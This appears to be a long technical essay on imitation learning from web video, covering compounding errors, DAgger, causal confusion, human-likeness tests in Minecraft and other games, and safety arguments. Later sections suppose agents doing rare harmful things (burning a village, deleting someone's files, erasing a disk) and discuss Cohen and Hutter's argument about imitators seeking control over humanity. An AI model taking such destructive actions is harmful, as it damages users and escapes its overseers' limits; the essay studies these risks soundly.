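A model that imitates weak players can still contain the knowledge of strong ones. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied positions where Maia-2 blunders at low ratings and finds the best move at high ones. They trained simple classifiers to detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a piece, from the model's internal activity. The classifiers were about 96% accurate at every rating. The researchers then retrained only the model's output layer to choose the best move. At ratings below 1,200, the retrained model found that move in 82.8% of these positions, up from 14.4%.

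Maia-2 could already solve the positions at its highest setting, so the retraining didn't have to teach it how to solve them. Unskilled behavior is therefore weak evidence that a behavior prior has limited ability. A policy that acts like a beginner may need little further training to act like the best players in its data.

Web videos rarely include the player's skill rating or a reliable statement of their goal, so developers have to infer these or train on a mix of skill levels and goals. Differences between demonstrators can help identify actions in unlabeled video, but a policy trained on all the demonstrators together still has to predict which kind of person will act next.

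### Frequency and approval

A policy cloned from thousands of people learns only how often they did things, not what they value. If most people accept a license agreement without reading it, the clone will too, although few of them would recommend doing so. The clone can play a game better than the people it imitates when their mistakes differ, but this doesn't add information about what they approve of.

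Restraint is especially hard to learn from video. A player who walks past a villager's chest may think taking the contents is wrong or may not have noticed the chest. The frames look the same either way, so the clone learns only how often people walk past. It has no basis for choosing between the two explanations when it reaches a chest that nobody could miss.

Bad behavior can matter even if it is rare in the data. Baker and colleagues considered that players might use blocks to write offensive messages, but expected this to be too rare for their model to reproduce. Whether the model reproduces it depends partly on how long the model runs. If people do something once in 10,000 hours, a model that copies them faithfully will do it about 100 times in a million hours.

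The history can also make rare behavior much more likely. Suppose one player in a thousand is a vandal, and the agent happens to do something that vandals do 50 times as often as others. The weight on vandals rises from 0.1% to almost 5%. Because the agent's own actions become part of its history, a single unlucky draw can make further vandalism more likely.

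## What happens when the agent leaves the recorded situations?

A cloned policy learns from situations people got into, but it has to act in the situations its own actions lead to. Researchers call this difference covariate shift. Suppose a Minecraft agent aims too low while chopping a tree and digs a hole under its feet. Few players in the videos stood in such a hole, so the policy had few examples to learn from, and its next action is more likely to be wrong too.

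### How one slip can spread

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Let ε be the probability that the clone acts differently from the demonstrator, averaged over the situations the demonstrator reaches. Until its first slip, the clone is still in those situations. If its errors are spread evenly over time, the probability that it has slipped by step t is at most tε. In the worst case, it wastes every step after that. The expected number of wasted steps in a task of T steps is then at most

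Σₜ tε = εT(T + 1)/2 ≈ εT²/2.

If the errors cluster at the start, the total can approach εT², the upper bound that Ross and Bagnell prove, so doubling the length of a task can quadruple the total.

Take ε = 0.0001 and T = 1,000. An agent that never recovers is still on course after t steps with probability 0.9999ᵗ, so it spends an average of

Σₜ (1 − 0.9999ᵗ) ≈ 48

steps off course. If it repaired each slip at once, the figure would be εT = 0.1. The gap is even wider over the 72,000 actions of an hour-long VPT game. The agent that repairs its slips loses about 7 steps, and the one that never recovers loses about 62,000, or 86% of the game.

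Most real slips fall somewhere in between. Climbing out of a hole takes a few seconds, while falling into lava can destroy everything the player has collected. People also act differently in the same situation, so for a prior trained on many people, a slip is an action that hardly anyone would have taken there, not just one that differs from one person's choice.

### Asking the demonstrator again

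The standard remedy is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) introduced in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. It works as follows:

1. Train a policy on the demonstrations.
2. Let the policy act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the demonstrator what they would have done in each of those situations.
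4. Add the answers to the data, retrain on everything, and repeat.

The policy then learns from the situations its own mistakes lead to. If it errs at rate ε in the situations it encounters, and the demonstrator needs at most u steps to correct any one mistake, then the mistakes made over T steps add at most uεT steps in total. This bound grows in proportion to T rather than T².

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart racing game with a human player as the demonstrator. Ordinary cloning didn't improve with more laps of data, because the player's laps were similar and never showed how to get back from the edge of the track. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds.

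DAgger isn't possible with web video because nobody can ask the uploader what they would have done in the situations the agent reaches. The loop in Torabi and colleagues' method gives an inverse dynamics model more experience, which improves its labels for the demonstrator's actions, but it can't reveal what the demonstrator would have done in other situations either.

Developers could hire other people to make the corrections. Correcting individual frames is hard in Minecraft, because a person would have to look at a frame from someone else's game and state how far they would move the mouse in the next twentieth of a second. It is easier to let them take over the controls when the agent gets into trouble. Either way, the agent would learn to recover as the hired players do, and the corrections would provide very little data compared with 70,000 hours of video.

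### When the quadratic cost disappears

Behavioral cloning often works better over long tasks than the quadratic bound suggests. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) explain why in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* They consider the probability P that the clone departs from the demonstrator anywhere in a whole game. Ross and Bagnell's argument gives P ≤ εT, and since a departure can waste at most T steps, the cost is at most εT². For a demonstrator who always acts the same way in the same situation, Foster and colleagues prove that cloning from n recorded games brings P down to the order of

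C/n,

where C measures how many different policies the network could represent. The length of the game doesn't appear. The cost is then at most on the order of TC/n, which is linear in T. If all that counts is a single prize at the end, the expected loss doesn't grow with T at all.

The two results agree if ε falls as the task gets longer. A recorded game ten times as long contains ten times as many examples, so the same number of games can cut the error per step to a tenth. Suppose the task in the worked case grows from 1,000 steps to 10,000. An agent that never recovers then spends about 3,700 steps off course, up from 48, if ε stays at 0.0001, but about 480 if ε falls to 0.00001.

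This depends on one rule being useful throughout the game. If every step needed its own rule, C would increase with T and the quadratic growth would return. The guarantee also improves more slowly with additional games when demonstrators choose at random. Foster and colleagues show that asking the demonstrator for corrections can't improve the guarantee under the same general conditions, although it does help in problems with extra structure, such as those where mistakes are easy to repair.

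The proof assumes that the network can represent the demonstrator's policy and that the recorded actions are the real ones. The second assumption fails for web video. Morin and colleagues showed that more video doesn't remove the errors a policy copies from an inverse dynamics model's labels, so ε can't fall below some minimum. Once ε stops falling, the quadratic growth returns as tasks get longer, at least where the agent can't recover from its mistakes. Many labeling errors are harmless, such as a key released one frame late, so the minimum that matters may be much lower than the labels' raw error rate.

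### Continuous actions and chunks

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) reaches a much gloomier conclusion about robots. It proves that a clone's error when it acts can exceed its error on the demonstrations by a factor that grows exponentially with the task length T. This holds even if the demonstrator is smooth and predictable and small disturbances die out on their own.

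A simple case shows how errors can grow in such a world. Let d be the agent's distance from the recorded path and u its correction. Left alone, the world halves the distance at every step:

d′ = 0.5d + u.

The demonstrator was always on the path, so the recordings contain only d = 0 and u = 0 and don't show how to respond to any other d. A clone that has learned u = 0.6d fits the recordings perfectly, but when it acts, any deviation grows by 10% each step (d′ = 1.1d). A deviation of 0.001 units becomes almost 14 units in 100 steps. In this example, the clone could avoid that growth by never responding to d. Simchowitz and colleagues construct harder problems in which no smooth, memoryless rule is safe for every world that fits the demonstrations.

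Their result doesn't contradict Foster and colleagues' because the two measure different things. An agent choosing among a few keys can make exactly the same choices as a person for a whole game. An agent that outputs a continuous force never matches a person exactly, so the probability of some departure is 1, and Foster and colleagues' limit on that probability isn't useful. The agent's performance then depends on whether small departures grow.

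Keyboards are less exposed to this problem because key presses are discrete. Mouse movements are nearly continuous, but VPT rounds them to 11 step sizes in each direction, and FDM-1 sorts them into 49 bins, which are narrow for small movements and wide for large ones. A policy can therefore pick the same bin as a person. Robot arms are still exposed, even when they are controlled through latent actions, because the action decoder has to output continuous movements.

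The exponential result doesn't apply if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the path, or if the policy has memory, makes abrupt changes, or uses randomness in a way that depends strongly on the situation, as diffusion policies can. Some of these exceptions match what robot engineers already do.

Another common technique is action chunking, in which the policy predicts several actions at once and carries them out before its next observation. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning for Continuous Control* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that chunks can prevent deviations from growing exponentially when the world is stable by itself. During a chunk, the agent can't respond wrongly to its own deviations, and the world has time to damp them. If the clone above applied its bad correction only every fourth step,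 a deviation of 1 would shrink to 0.14 over four steps instead of growing to 1.46.

Chunks also reduce the number of separate decisions. In *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware*, Zhao, Kumar and colleagues (2023) found that average success on simulated two-armed tasks rose from 1% with single actions to 44% with chunks of 100 actions, and fell slightly with longer chunks. But the agent can't react to anything that happens during a chunk, so chunking can make things worse in an unstable task, such as balancing a pole, where small deviations grow unless the agent keeps correcting them.

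FDM-1 gets some of the same benefit without acting blindly. With every mouse movement, its policy also predicts where the next click will land. Standard Intelligence found that this helps the policy produce accurate trajectories.

### Copying the previous action

A policy with access to its recent past can use it as a shortcut. Suppose a player repeatedly holds the attack button for 60 frames and then walks for 60. A policy that repeats the previous action is right in 59 frames out of 60, or 98% of the time, without using anything else on the screen. It is wrong only when the player decides to switch actions. When this policy acts for itself, it keeps repeating its own last action, so if it starts out walking, it never attacks.

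*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) studies the general problem. Its example is a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A policy trained to copy the driver learns to brake when the light is on, although braking is what turns the light on. If the policy can't see the light, it has to learn to brake for pedestrians. Seeing the light makes the policy better at predicting the recorded driving but worse at driving. The researchers found the same effect in simulated control tasks and Atari games when they added the previous action to the policy's input.

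Removing past actions from the input isn't always enough, because the frames can reveal them. In Minecraft, for example, a swinging arm shows that the player was just attacking. In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) train the policy's internal summary of recent frames to contain as little as possible about the previous action beyond what is needed to predict the next one. Giving more weight to moments when the demonstrator changes actions also discourages the policy from simply repeating the previous action.

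FDM-1's policy receives its past actions directly, interleaved with the frames. In small experiments, Standard Intelligence hid the action events to slow overfitting, since a computer screen usually shows what the actions did. In the company's driving test, a version of FDM-1 began with 50% accuracy at choosing between steering left, steering right and doing nothing, better than a version without pretraining on internet video. But a policy could also score well on such a test by copying its past actions. The stronger evidence is that after less than an hour of driving data, the policy could take a car through the turns around a block in San Francisco.

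### Treating a slip as evidence of a weak player

Errors in a policy's history can also make it imitate less skilled people, even when it is still able to choose well. In the earlier example of experts and beginners choosing tools, three correct choices raise the weight on experts to 88%, which gives the clone a 73% chance of choosing correctly again. If lag or a network error then makes it pick the wrong tool twice, the weight on experts drops to 31% and the chance of a correct choice drops to 38%.

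A perfect clone would slip exactly as often as the players did, so treating its slips as a player's choices would do no harm. Real clones make additional slips and treat those as a player's choices too. One error then makes further errors more likely, so an agent can approach the worst case in Ross and Bagnell's bound.

The cause is what Ortega and colleagues call self-delusion, and the remedy is again to learn from an action's effects and not from the action itself. If a is the agent's action and o′ the next observation, the correct update is

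p(e | do(a), o′) ∝ p(e) p(o′ | e, a),

where "do" marks the action as the agent's own choice, not a demonstrator's. The ordinary update contains an additional factor πₑ(a), the probability that demonstrator e would have chosen a. In the example with the tools, the game responds to everyone in the same way, so the agent's own choices would no longer change the weights at all.

However, an agent at a fork must let a first step to the left influence its second, or it will dither. It should stick to its choices without drawing conclusions from its accidents, but the video gives it no way to distinguish choices from accidents. Supplying the skill level as a fixed input, as the chess models do, partly solves this, because a blunder then doesn't change whom the model is meant to imitate. Ortega and colleagues' solution is to train the agent on its own actions, with the expert supplying the actions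 they would have taken. DAgger needs the same information, which web video can't provide.

### What is missing from web video

When uploaders edit out their failures, they also remove footage of how they recovered. Tutorials show especially few mistakes because they are meant to demonstrate the right way. Selecting skilled players similarly gives the policy better actions to copy in ordinary situations but fewer examples of getting out of bad ones.

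The variety of web video partly makes up for this. One player's mistake may put them in a situation that another player reached on purpose, and VPT's searches for beginners' videos probably brought in a lot of clumsy play. Lu and colleagues suggested that long recordings may also teach an agent to keep going after a mistake.

Short memory also causes failures. VPT's policy has a six-second memory, so if it walks into a dead end, turns around and walks for ten seconds, the dead end is no longer in memory and it may go back in. Forgetting also has an advantage: a mistake stops counting as evidence about the player after six seconds, unless it has visibly changed the world. FDM-1's much longer memory helps it keep track of a long task, but also lets a mistake influence its behavior for much longer.

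Timing is another source of covariate shift. In a recording, every frame is up to date when the action happens, but a live agent's screen has changed by the time its command arrives. Suppose the pointer is 90 pixels from a button and the policy moves it half the remaining distance in each frame. Without delay, the pointer approaches the button smoothly. If the picture is two frames old, a delay of only 67 milliseconds at 30 frames a second, the policy keeps responding to distance the pointer has covered and overshoots the button by 68 pixels before turning back.

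FDM-1 never encountered lag in training, so Standard Intelligence removed as much of it as possible. It put the processors in the same region as the virtual computers the agent operates and wrote its own software for sending the inputs. Going from screen capture to action takes 11 milliseconds, a third of a frame. An agent controlling someone's home computer over the internet would usually have longer and less regular delays.

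These problems may not show up in the loss on recorded data, so developers have to let the agent act to find them. Standard Intelligence can run more than a million trials an hour on 80,000 virtual computers. Its system can also save the complete state of a computer and start many copies from it, so an agent's mistake in one copy doesn't affect the others.

### Games of more than 20 hours

Agents have quickly improved at long runs. VPT's agents played for an hour in 2022. *Lumine* (2025) describes a ByteDance agent that completed a five-hour storyline in the role-playing game Genshin Impact. It received five frames a second and produced 30 keyboard and mouse actions a second, so it responded to each frame with a short sequence of actions.

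Zou (2026) reports in *Lumine 2* that the agent's successor completed the main stories of two big-budget games, Cyberpunk 2077 in 23.7 hours and Marvel's Spider-Man 2 in about 23, using only the picture on the screen and a keyboard and mouse. Faisal (2026), in *Open AI Agent Lumine 2 Beats Cyberpunk 2077 in 23.7 Hours*, compares the Cyberpunk time with the 27.3 hours an average player needs. Lumine 2 also finished a Cyberpunk expansion that was absent from its training data, and made hours of progress in all 14 unfamiliar games among the 35 it was tested on.

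Lumine 2 acts five times a second, so the Cyberpunk run took about 427,000 steps. With ε = 0.0001, an agent that never recovered would go off course after 33 minutes on average. Lumine 2 must therefore make mistakes extremely rarely or recover from them often, and the second is more likely. Games like these make recovery easier because a player who dies usually restarts from a recent checkpoint. As Faisal points out, the published results don't include success rates or numbers of retries, so it's unclear how much Lumine 2 had to recover.

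Recovery was decisive in another long run. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) describes four agents that killed the Ender Dragon, the game's final boss, after 27 hours and 14 minutes. The agents died 605 times on the way. They wrote 2,783 programs to control their characters and debugged the ones that failed. They also retrieved the items that teammates dropped when they died. They could work out how to recover without having watched anyone do it, and pure behavioral cloning doesn't provide this ability.

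Lumine 2 combines both approaches to some extent. It starts from Qwen3.5-9B, a general vision-language model, and can write out its reasoning before it acts. According to Zou, basic control is no longer the main obstacle, and its recurring failures come mainly from memory and from difficulty learning during play. The agent keeps the last 24 seconds of frames, four times as much as VPT. For anything older, it relies on up to 15 earlier passages of its own reasoning, as Local Model Watch's *「Lumine2-GGUF」ゲーム操作特化型視覚言語モデル* (2026) explains. If it sees a door code and doesn't mention it in its reasoning, it loses the code within half a minute.

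Lumine 2 is weaker evidence about learning from unlabeled video. In the summary of the work, Zou describes the training data as more than 10,000 hours of gameplay from 134 games but doesn't specify whether software recorded the players' inputs or a model inferred them. A well-funded team could record inputs directly for that many hours. The results show that a policy trained on gameplay can stay on course for a day, but not that one trained on inferred actions can.

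### Stalling or acting wrongly

When an agent is in a situation its data doesn't cover, it may stall or confidently do the wrong thing, and both are common. It stalls when it copies an action such as waiting, switches back and forth between two options, or forgets that an attempt has failed. Stalling wastes time but usually does little damage.

A policy can make confident errors outside the recorded situations because it must assign probabilities to actions in every situation, but cloning trains those probabilities only in recorded ones. Nothing in cloning makes the policy less certain elsewhere. If an unfamiliar scene resembles a familiar one, the policy may fluently carry out the familiar behavior. For example, an agent that mistakes a villager for a tree will start chopping.

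When developers remove idle footage from the training data, they probably make the agent more likely to act in a confusing situation. People often stop when they are unsure what to do, so an agent trained without that footage, like those of Baker and colleagues and Magne and colleagues, has few examples of pausing to learn from.

A wrong action can do more harm when its effects reach beyond the game. Lumine 2 sends its key presses and clicks to the whole computer, so if another window pops up over the game, the agent's next click goes to that window. According to Local Model Watch, Lumine 2's developers advise running it under supervision on a separate or virtual machine with no personal data.

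## How human-like is the behavior when it is measured?

To find out how human-like a policy is, developers have to compare its behavior with people's, because how far it gets in a game doesn't show this. An agent can finish a 20-hour game without playing like a person, and a policy with human habits can make almost no progress. Researchers have tried counting events, comparing distributions of actions, training classifiers and asking human judges.

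### Why loss and success are poor measures

A cloned policy's loss on held-out recordings seems like a natural measure of how closely it matches people. But the loss is an average over frames, and most frames show only walking, digging or looking around. In an hour of Minecraft, or 72,000 actions, Baker and colleagues' contractors made 5.44 crafting tables on average, while the policy cloned from web video made 0.19. Suppose each table takes one decision, which people make with probability p = 5.44/72,000 in any frame and the policy with probability q = 0.19/72,000. The difference then adds only

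p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≈ 0.0002 nats

to the average loss per frame. The policy makes tables 29 times less often than the contractors do, and the loss barely changes.

The loss also can't show how the policy behaves after its own mistakes. Baker and colleagues found that loss didn't consistently track performance in the game, which slowed their work. Their main policy's loss on web video fell throughout training, but its collecting and crafting stopped improving about a third of the way through. Later versions still gave better results than earlier ones after further cloning on recordings of house building, so the falling loss reflected useful learning that didn't show in the policy's own play.

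Success rates leave out manner altogether. An agent could match people at finding diamonds by digging in a way that no person would.

### Counting events

Event rates are easy to compute and understand. They revealed the early VPT clones that did nothing in 95% of frames, and they show that the main clone doesn't craft like the contractors. It is less clear whether the clone crafts differently from the people in the web videos it learned from. Those videos often show a game already in progress, when the player may have a crafting table, while the clone started each test in a new world. A fairer comparison would use people similar to those in the videos and start them in new worlds too.

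*BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto et al., 2023) provides reference figures for more specific tasks. Its data come from the MineRL BASALT competitions, where agents attempt Minecraft tasks that are hard to score automatically. The tasks are finding a cave, making and photographing a waterfall, building an animal pen, and building a house that suits its village. In nearly 14,000 recordings, people took an average of one minute to find a cave and six and a half minutes to build a house. They right-clicked about 180 times per house, mostly to place blocks. An agent that never right-clicks can't have built a house, but a count near 180 doesn't show that it has, since it may have just scattered blocks on the ground. Milani and colleagues warn developers not to train agents toward such counts because they are easy to exploit.

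Averages also don't show how events are spread across games. An agent that makes ten tables in every tenth game and none in the others has the same average as one that makes one table in every game. Counts leave out the circumstances too, so an agent could place as many torches as people do, but only in daylight.

### Comparing whole distributions

Comparing distributions instead of averages solves part of the problem. One common measure is the Wasserstein distance, the least average change needed to turn one distribution into the other. For two equally large sets of numbers, it is enough to sort both and compare them in order:

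W = (1/n) Σ |xᵢ − yᵢ|.

If people turn the camera by 0, 0, 10 and 10 degrees in four similar situations, and an agent turns it by 5 degrees every time, the averages are identical but the Wasserstein distance W is 5 degrees. W can therefore reveal an agent that averages two human choices. Unlike KL divergence, it also accounts for how close two different turns are, such as 10 and 11 degrees.

Microsoft's World and Human Action Model (WHAM), published in *Nature* in 2025, uses this distance. WHAM learned from recordings of people playing Bleeding Edge, a team combat game, and it continues a short stretch of play by generating both the picture and the controller actions. Its developers measured three properties:

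- Consistency is how closely the generated video resembles real footage of the game.
- Diversity is how closely the range of generated actions matches the range of people's actions, measured by the Wasserstein distance.
- Persistency is whether an object that a designer adds to a frame, such as a new character, stays in the frames that follow.

Consistency and persistency measure the generated world more than the player in it. Diversity measures the player, but it compares only how often each action occurs overall. A human recording with its actions shuffled into random order would get a perfect score, even though the character would move aimlessly.

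The ideal comparison would cover whole games, including the order of events and what led to each action. Researchers can't make this comparison directly because hardly any two hour-long games are the same, so they have to reduce each game to a few features. An agent can still differ from people in any feature they leave out.

### Trained classifiers

A classifier can look for differences that nobody thought to count. Developers give it clips of people and agents and train it to tell which is which. If half the clips are human, the highest accuracy that any classifier can reach on a single clip is

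½ + ½ TV(p, q), where TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|

and p and q are the probabilities of each possible clip under people and under the agent. TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 for identical behavior to 1 for behavior that never overlaps. A classifier that is right 75% of the time therefore proves that the distance is at least 0.5. One that is right half the time proves nothing, because it may simply be a bad classifier.

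In *Navigation Turing Test (NTT)*, Devlin, Georgescu and colleagues (2021) trained six classifiers to distinguish human players from two reinforcement learning agents, using clips from a 3D combat game in which a character runs to a marked goal. The symbolic agent received only numbers, such as its position and the direction of the goal, while the hybrid agent also received a coarse depth image. The human training clips came from four players and the human test clips from three others.

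The two best classifiers used only the character's coordinates and identified 85% of the test clips correctly. The weakest used a picture of the route from above and identified 58%. But none of the classifiers agreed well with human judges about which of the two agents seemed more human. A classifier that can distinguish an agent from a person may therefore still fail to show whether a new version of the agent is more human-like. Devlin and colleagues advise against using these classifiers as a reward, because an agent can learn to exploit a fixed classifier's weaknesses instead of becoming more human-like.

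### Judges watching a character run

Devlin and colleagues compared the classifiers with 60 human judges recruited from their own company. Each judge watched ten pairs of clips and answered "Which video is more likely to be human?" for each pair. Six of the pairs showed a person and an agent. Thirty judges saw the hybrid agent in these pairs and picked out the person 84% of the time. The other 30 saw the symbolic agent and were right 77% of the time.

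The remaining four pairs compared the two agents with each other, and judges usually found the hybrid agent more human. Yet the hybrid agent was, if anything, easier to tell from a real person. The clips differed between the groups, and Devlin and colleagues suggest that what people have just watched may affect their judgment. Either way, a human-likeness score from one test may not carry over to another.

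Milani, Juliani and colleagues (2023), in *Navigates Like Me*, repeated the test with online workers and added their own agent. They had noticed that the older agents swung the camera wildly, ran into walls and sometimes moved too slowly. They trained the new agent without human demonstrations, giving it a small penalty for each of these faults and letting it turn by finer angles.

This time, judges watched six pairs of videos and answered the question "Which video navigates more like a human would in the real world?" Fifty judges compared people with the hybrid agent, and another 50 compared people with the symbolic agent. In both groups, the median judge correctly identified the human in about five of the six pairs. Among the 92 judges who compared people with the new agent, the median was three of six, no better than guessing. All three agents reached the goal in about 12 seconds on average,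 so speed doesn't explain the difference.

In *Navigates Like Me*, an agent passes if the 95% confidence interval for the judges' median accuracy includes 50%. This standard is lenient because a small study tends to produce a wide interval, which is more likely to include 50%. The result held up in repeated samples of 50 judges, but all 92 judges had watched the same six pairs of clips. Adding judges therefore improves the estimate of how people see those six runs, but doesn't show how the agent behaves in others.

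Judges mostly explained their choices by how smoothly the character moved, how it responded to its surroundings and whether it seemed to have a goal. Some also mentioned collisions. The more accurate judges tended to associate smooth movement with people, while the less accurate more often took it as a sign of a machine, apparently because they expected machines to be perfect. Experience with games made no measurable difference. Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy. Judges were about equally unsure about the symbolic agent, which they usually detected, and the new agent, which they didn't.

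They also disagreed about what the question meant. One ruled out a character because a person who jumped from that height would be badly hurt. Another thought a brief bump into a wall looked human because players get distracted.

Judges compare behavior with their idea of how people behave, which may not match the people in the training videos. An agent that copied real players accurately would sometimes bump into walls. Judges could rate it as less human-like than an agent trained to avoid everything that looks robotic, even if that second agent had never learned from a person.

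### The BASALT competitions

The BASALT competitions tested longer and more varied behavior. *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes the first competition, which took place before VPT existed. Ten teams entered agents for all four tasks. Contractors watched videos of two agents attempting the same task and chose the one that did better. For a separate prize, they chose the more human-like agent.

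The team KAIROS won both. Its agent combined a navigation network cloned from human demonstrations, hand-written routines for tasks such as building, and a script that switched between them. The most human-like entry therefore only partly imitated people. The prize compared the entries only with one another, so it doesn't show that any of them would have passed for a person.

In 2022 the organizers gave every team VPT's models and a baseline, VPT further trained to imitate human demonstrations of each task. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) reports 3,049 usable comparisons by 65 online workers, who had to pass a quiz about Minecraft. The workers also saw videos of two human experts and an agent that acted at random. The scores below are averages over the four tasks, from a rating system that infers skill from wins and losses.

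| Player | How it worked | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Human expert 2 | Person | 2.43 |
| Human expert 1 | Person | 2.17 |
| GoUp (first place) | VPT for movement, image detectors and scripts | 0.73 |
| UniTeam (second place) | Actions copied from similar human recordings | 0.13 |
| Baseline | VPT cloned on demonstrations of each task | −0.32 |
| Random | Random actions | −1.35 |

These scores measure how well each player did the task. The judges also answered the question, "Which player seemed more human-like (rather than a bot or computer player)?" Milani and colleagues report that no learned agent beat the human experts on this or any other quality in the evaluation data. Both experts were among the paper's authors, so an ordinary player might have been easier to match.

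UniTeam's agent used VPT's network to search recordings of people for the moment most similar to its current situation, then copied what the person did next. It searched again when the two situations became too different, or after 128 steps at the latest. Its behavior as a whole was far from a human performance, even though almost every short run of actions came from a person.

VPT's pretraining helped with movement. Milani and colleagues found that the 2022 entries could all get around the world and differed mainly in whether they could place blocks and act coherently. *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024) attributes the fine-tuned agents' trouble with long plans in three of the tasks (making a waterfall, building a pen and building a house) to VPT's short memory. A judge who saw only ten seconds of an agent walking would have missed these problems.

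The judges' answers about human-likeness may partly reflect skill, since the same form asked which player was better overall. One judge explained a choice by writing that the losing player "did nothing and still behaved like a bot". Judges also called 28% to 44% of the 2022 comparisons a draw, depending on the task, down from 80% the year before.

One question in the house-building task came closer to testing whether behavior stays within human bounds. Judges had to say whether the player harmed the village, for example by damaging a house, taking animals from a pen or attacking a villager. But Milani and colleagues point out that the random agent is likely to do well on this question. It can hardly do anything, so it can do little damage. Low harm is evidence of restraint only if the agent was able to cause harm and had something to gain from it.

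### Beating Minecraft without playing like a person

The four Gemini 4 Argon agents that killed the Ender Dragon in 2026 did so without playing like humans. Each agent wrote short programs, which a software library called Mineflayer carried out in the game, and then received a text description of the result. The agents did not see the screen or press keys. The median program ran for 33.5 seconds. Faldor and colleagues note that the library also gave the agents information that no player can see, including the blocks behind solid rock and the dragon's internal state.

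Players find the stronghold, the underground structure that leads to the dragon, by throwing an item called an Eye of Ender and watching which way it flies. One agent threw two eyes from different places, recorded their positions every 50 milliseconds and calculated where their lines of flight would cross. The calculated point was 43 meters from the right room, which was more than a kilometer from the agents' village.

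Their finishing time of 27 hours would not have distinguished the agents from human players. People report a median of 45 hours for the game's main story, and the fastest players need less than seven minutes. The comparison is loose because the agents played as a team of four on the Easy setting. Their death count would have been more revealing. The four players died 605 times in total, or about once every 11 minutes each. Each player also had a program running only about 40% of the time, so a viewer would probably have seen characters standing around while the agents read results and wrote code.

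Some of the agents' behavior resembled that of human players. They divided up the work, warned one another about dangers, and jumped into the void as a shortcut home. Gemini had learned a great deal about Minecraft in training, and the game rewards some of these habits, so an agent can act like people without having imitated video of them.

### Testing rare and high-stakes behavior

All the tests with human judges used recordings of ordinary tasks, and most of the recordings were short. The navigation clips lasted seconds, and the character couldn't attack anyone. Such clips can show that an agent moves like a person, but the agent has few chances in them to do anything serious.

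Suppose an agent plays exactly as people do, except that it burns down a village in one game out of 1,000, which people never do. The total variation distance between its games and people's is 0.001, so even a perfect judge who watches one whole game can tell the agent from a person only 50.05% of the time. If an agent does no harm over n independent games, its true rate of harm could still be as high as about 3/n for large n, at the 95% confidence level, so ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 harmless games. After only six, the rate could still be as high as 39%.

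A more useful test would put people and the agent in the same situations, where people would usually hold back. In Minecraft, the player might need wood when the nearest source is a villager's house. On a computer, the quickest way to free up disk space might be to delete someone else's files. Testers would record how often people and the agent take the wood or delete the files, then increase the possible damage while keeping everything else the same. If people hold back more as the possible damage grows and the agent doesn't, it has not learned their limits, even if it matches them when the possible damage is small.

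Some tests should start from situations the agent reached through its own mistakes, with people taking over from the same point. This would show what people do in situations that web video rarely covers. The tests should also be interactive. For example, Milani and colleagues suggest that a judge could block an agent's path instead of only watching.

Such a test would be harder to run on people than on agents. Developers can start thousands of copies of an agent from one saved state, but a person can be surprised by a situation only once. If none of 300 people crosses the line, the true human rate could still be 1%. The test could then show that an agent crosses the line far more often than people do, but if people cross it much less than 1% of the time, the test could not show that the agent is as careful as they are.

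## Why might imitation keep an agent within human bounds?

Tests can't establish that an agent will never do something extremely rare, so anyone who wants assurance about disasters also needs an argument about how the agent works. Cohen and Hutter offer one for advanced imitators of humans:

1. Training pushes the policy toward a single target, which is to predict what people do.
2. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people who did so would then accept human extinction.
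3. An agent that did both would be a very poor imitation of a person, and easy to tell apart from one.
4. A good predictor of people therefore gives such conduct very little probability, and an agent that acts on its predictions is very unlikely to engage in it.

They think this puts the burden of proof on skeptics, who must explain how training an agent to be indistinguishable from humans could produce one so unlike a human.

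The conclusion covers only human extinction. The same reasoning applies to lesser harms, but its second step is weaker there because people do cause such harms. Many have deleted a colleague's files, for example, though nobody has conquered the world. The argument also assumes that the agent imitates well, which current agents often fail to do in situations their data don't cover.

### The low price of a rare mistake

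Behavioral cloning barely penalizes a policy for giving a tiny probability to something people never do. Suppose a policy gives such an action a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ in every frame. Over the roughly 5 billion frames of VPT's video, this adds about half a nat to the total loss, which is too little for training to correct reliably. But if copies of the agent then play for a total of a million hours, or 72 billion frames, they will take the action about seven times.

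This matters less for disasters that need a long plan. Taking over a government requires many actions, and a thousand unlikely actions in a row are far less likely than one. The protection weakens if the early steps make the later ones more likely, as when an agent treats its own vandalism as a sign that it is imitating a vandal. It disappears when a single click does the damage, such as confirming a command to erase a disk.

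Cohen and colleagues proved a limit on the probability of such events in online imitation. Their guarantee relies on an unusual imitator that deliberately underestimates the probability of every action and uses the remaining probability to ask the demonstrator. Suppose two predictions of a person are still plausible. In one, she opens a private folder with probability 0.2 and leaves it alone with probability 0.8. In the other, she never opens it. A cautious imitator could use the lower probability for each action. It would then leave the folder alone with probability 0.8, ask her with probability 0.2, and never open the folder on its own initiative.

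A policy cloned from web video has nobody to ask, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it.

### Harm in the record, and power missing from it

People do cause harm, and a faithful imitator will copy it, as VPT's developers warned. One answer is to choose demonstrators who behave safely. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) argues that imitation learning has a safety benefit because it tries to produce only what safe humans would produce. A developer could vet a few hundred contractors, but could hardly vet everyone in 70,000 hours of web video.

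Video games complicate the problem because a player who shoots a pedestrian in a game usually wouldn't consider doing it elsewhere, and the video doesn't record that attitude. A prior trained on both games and office work has to learn from the picture alone where the game's rules stop applying.

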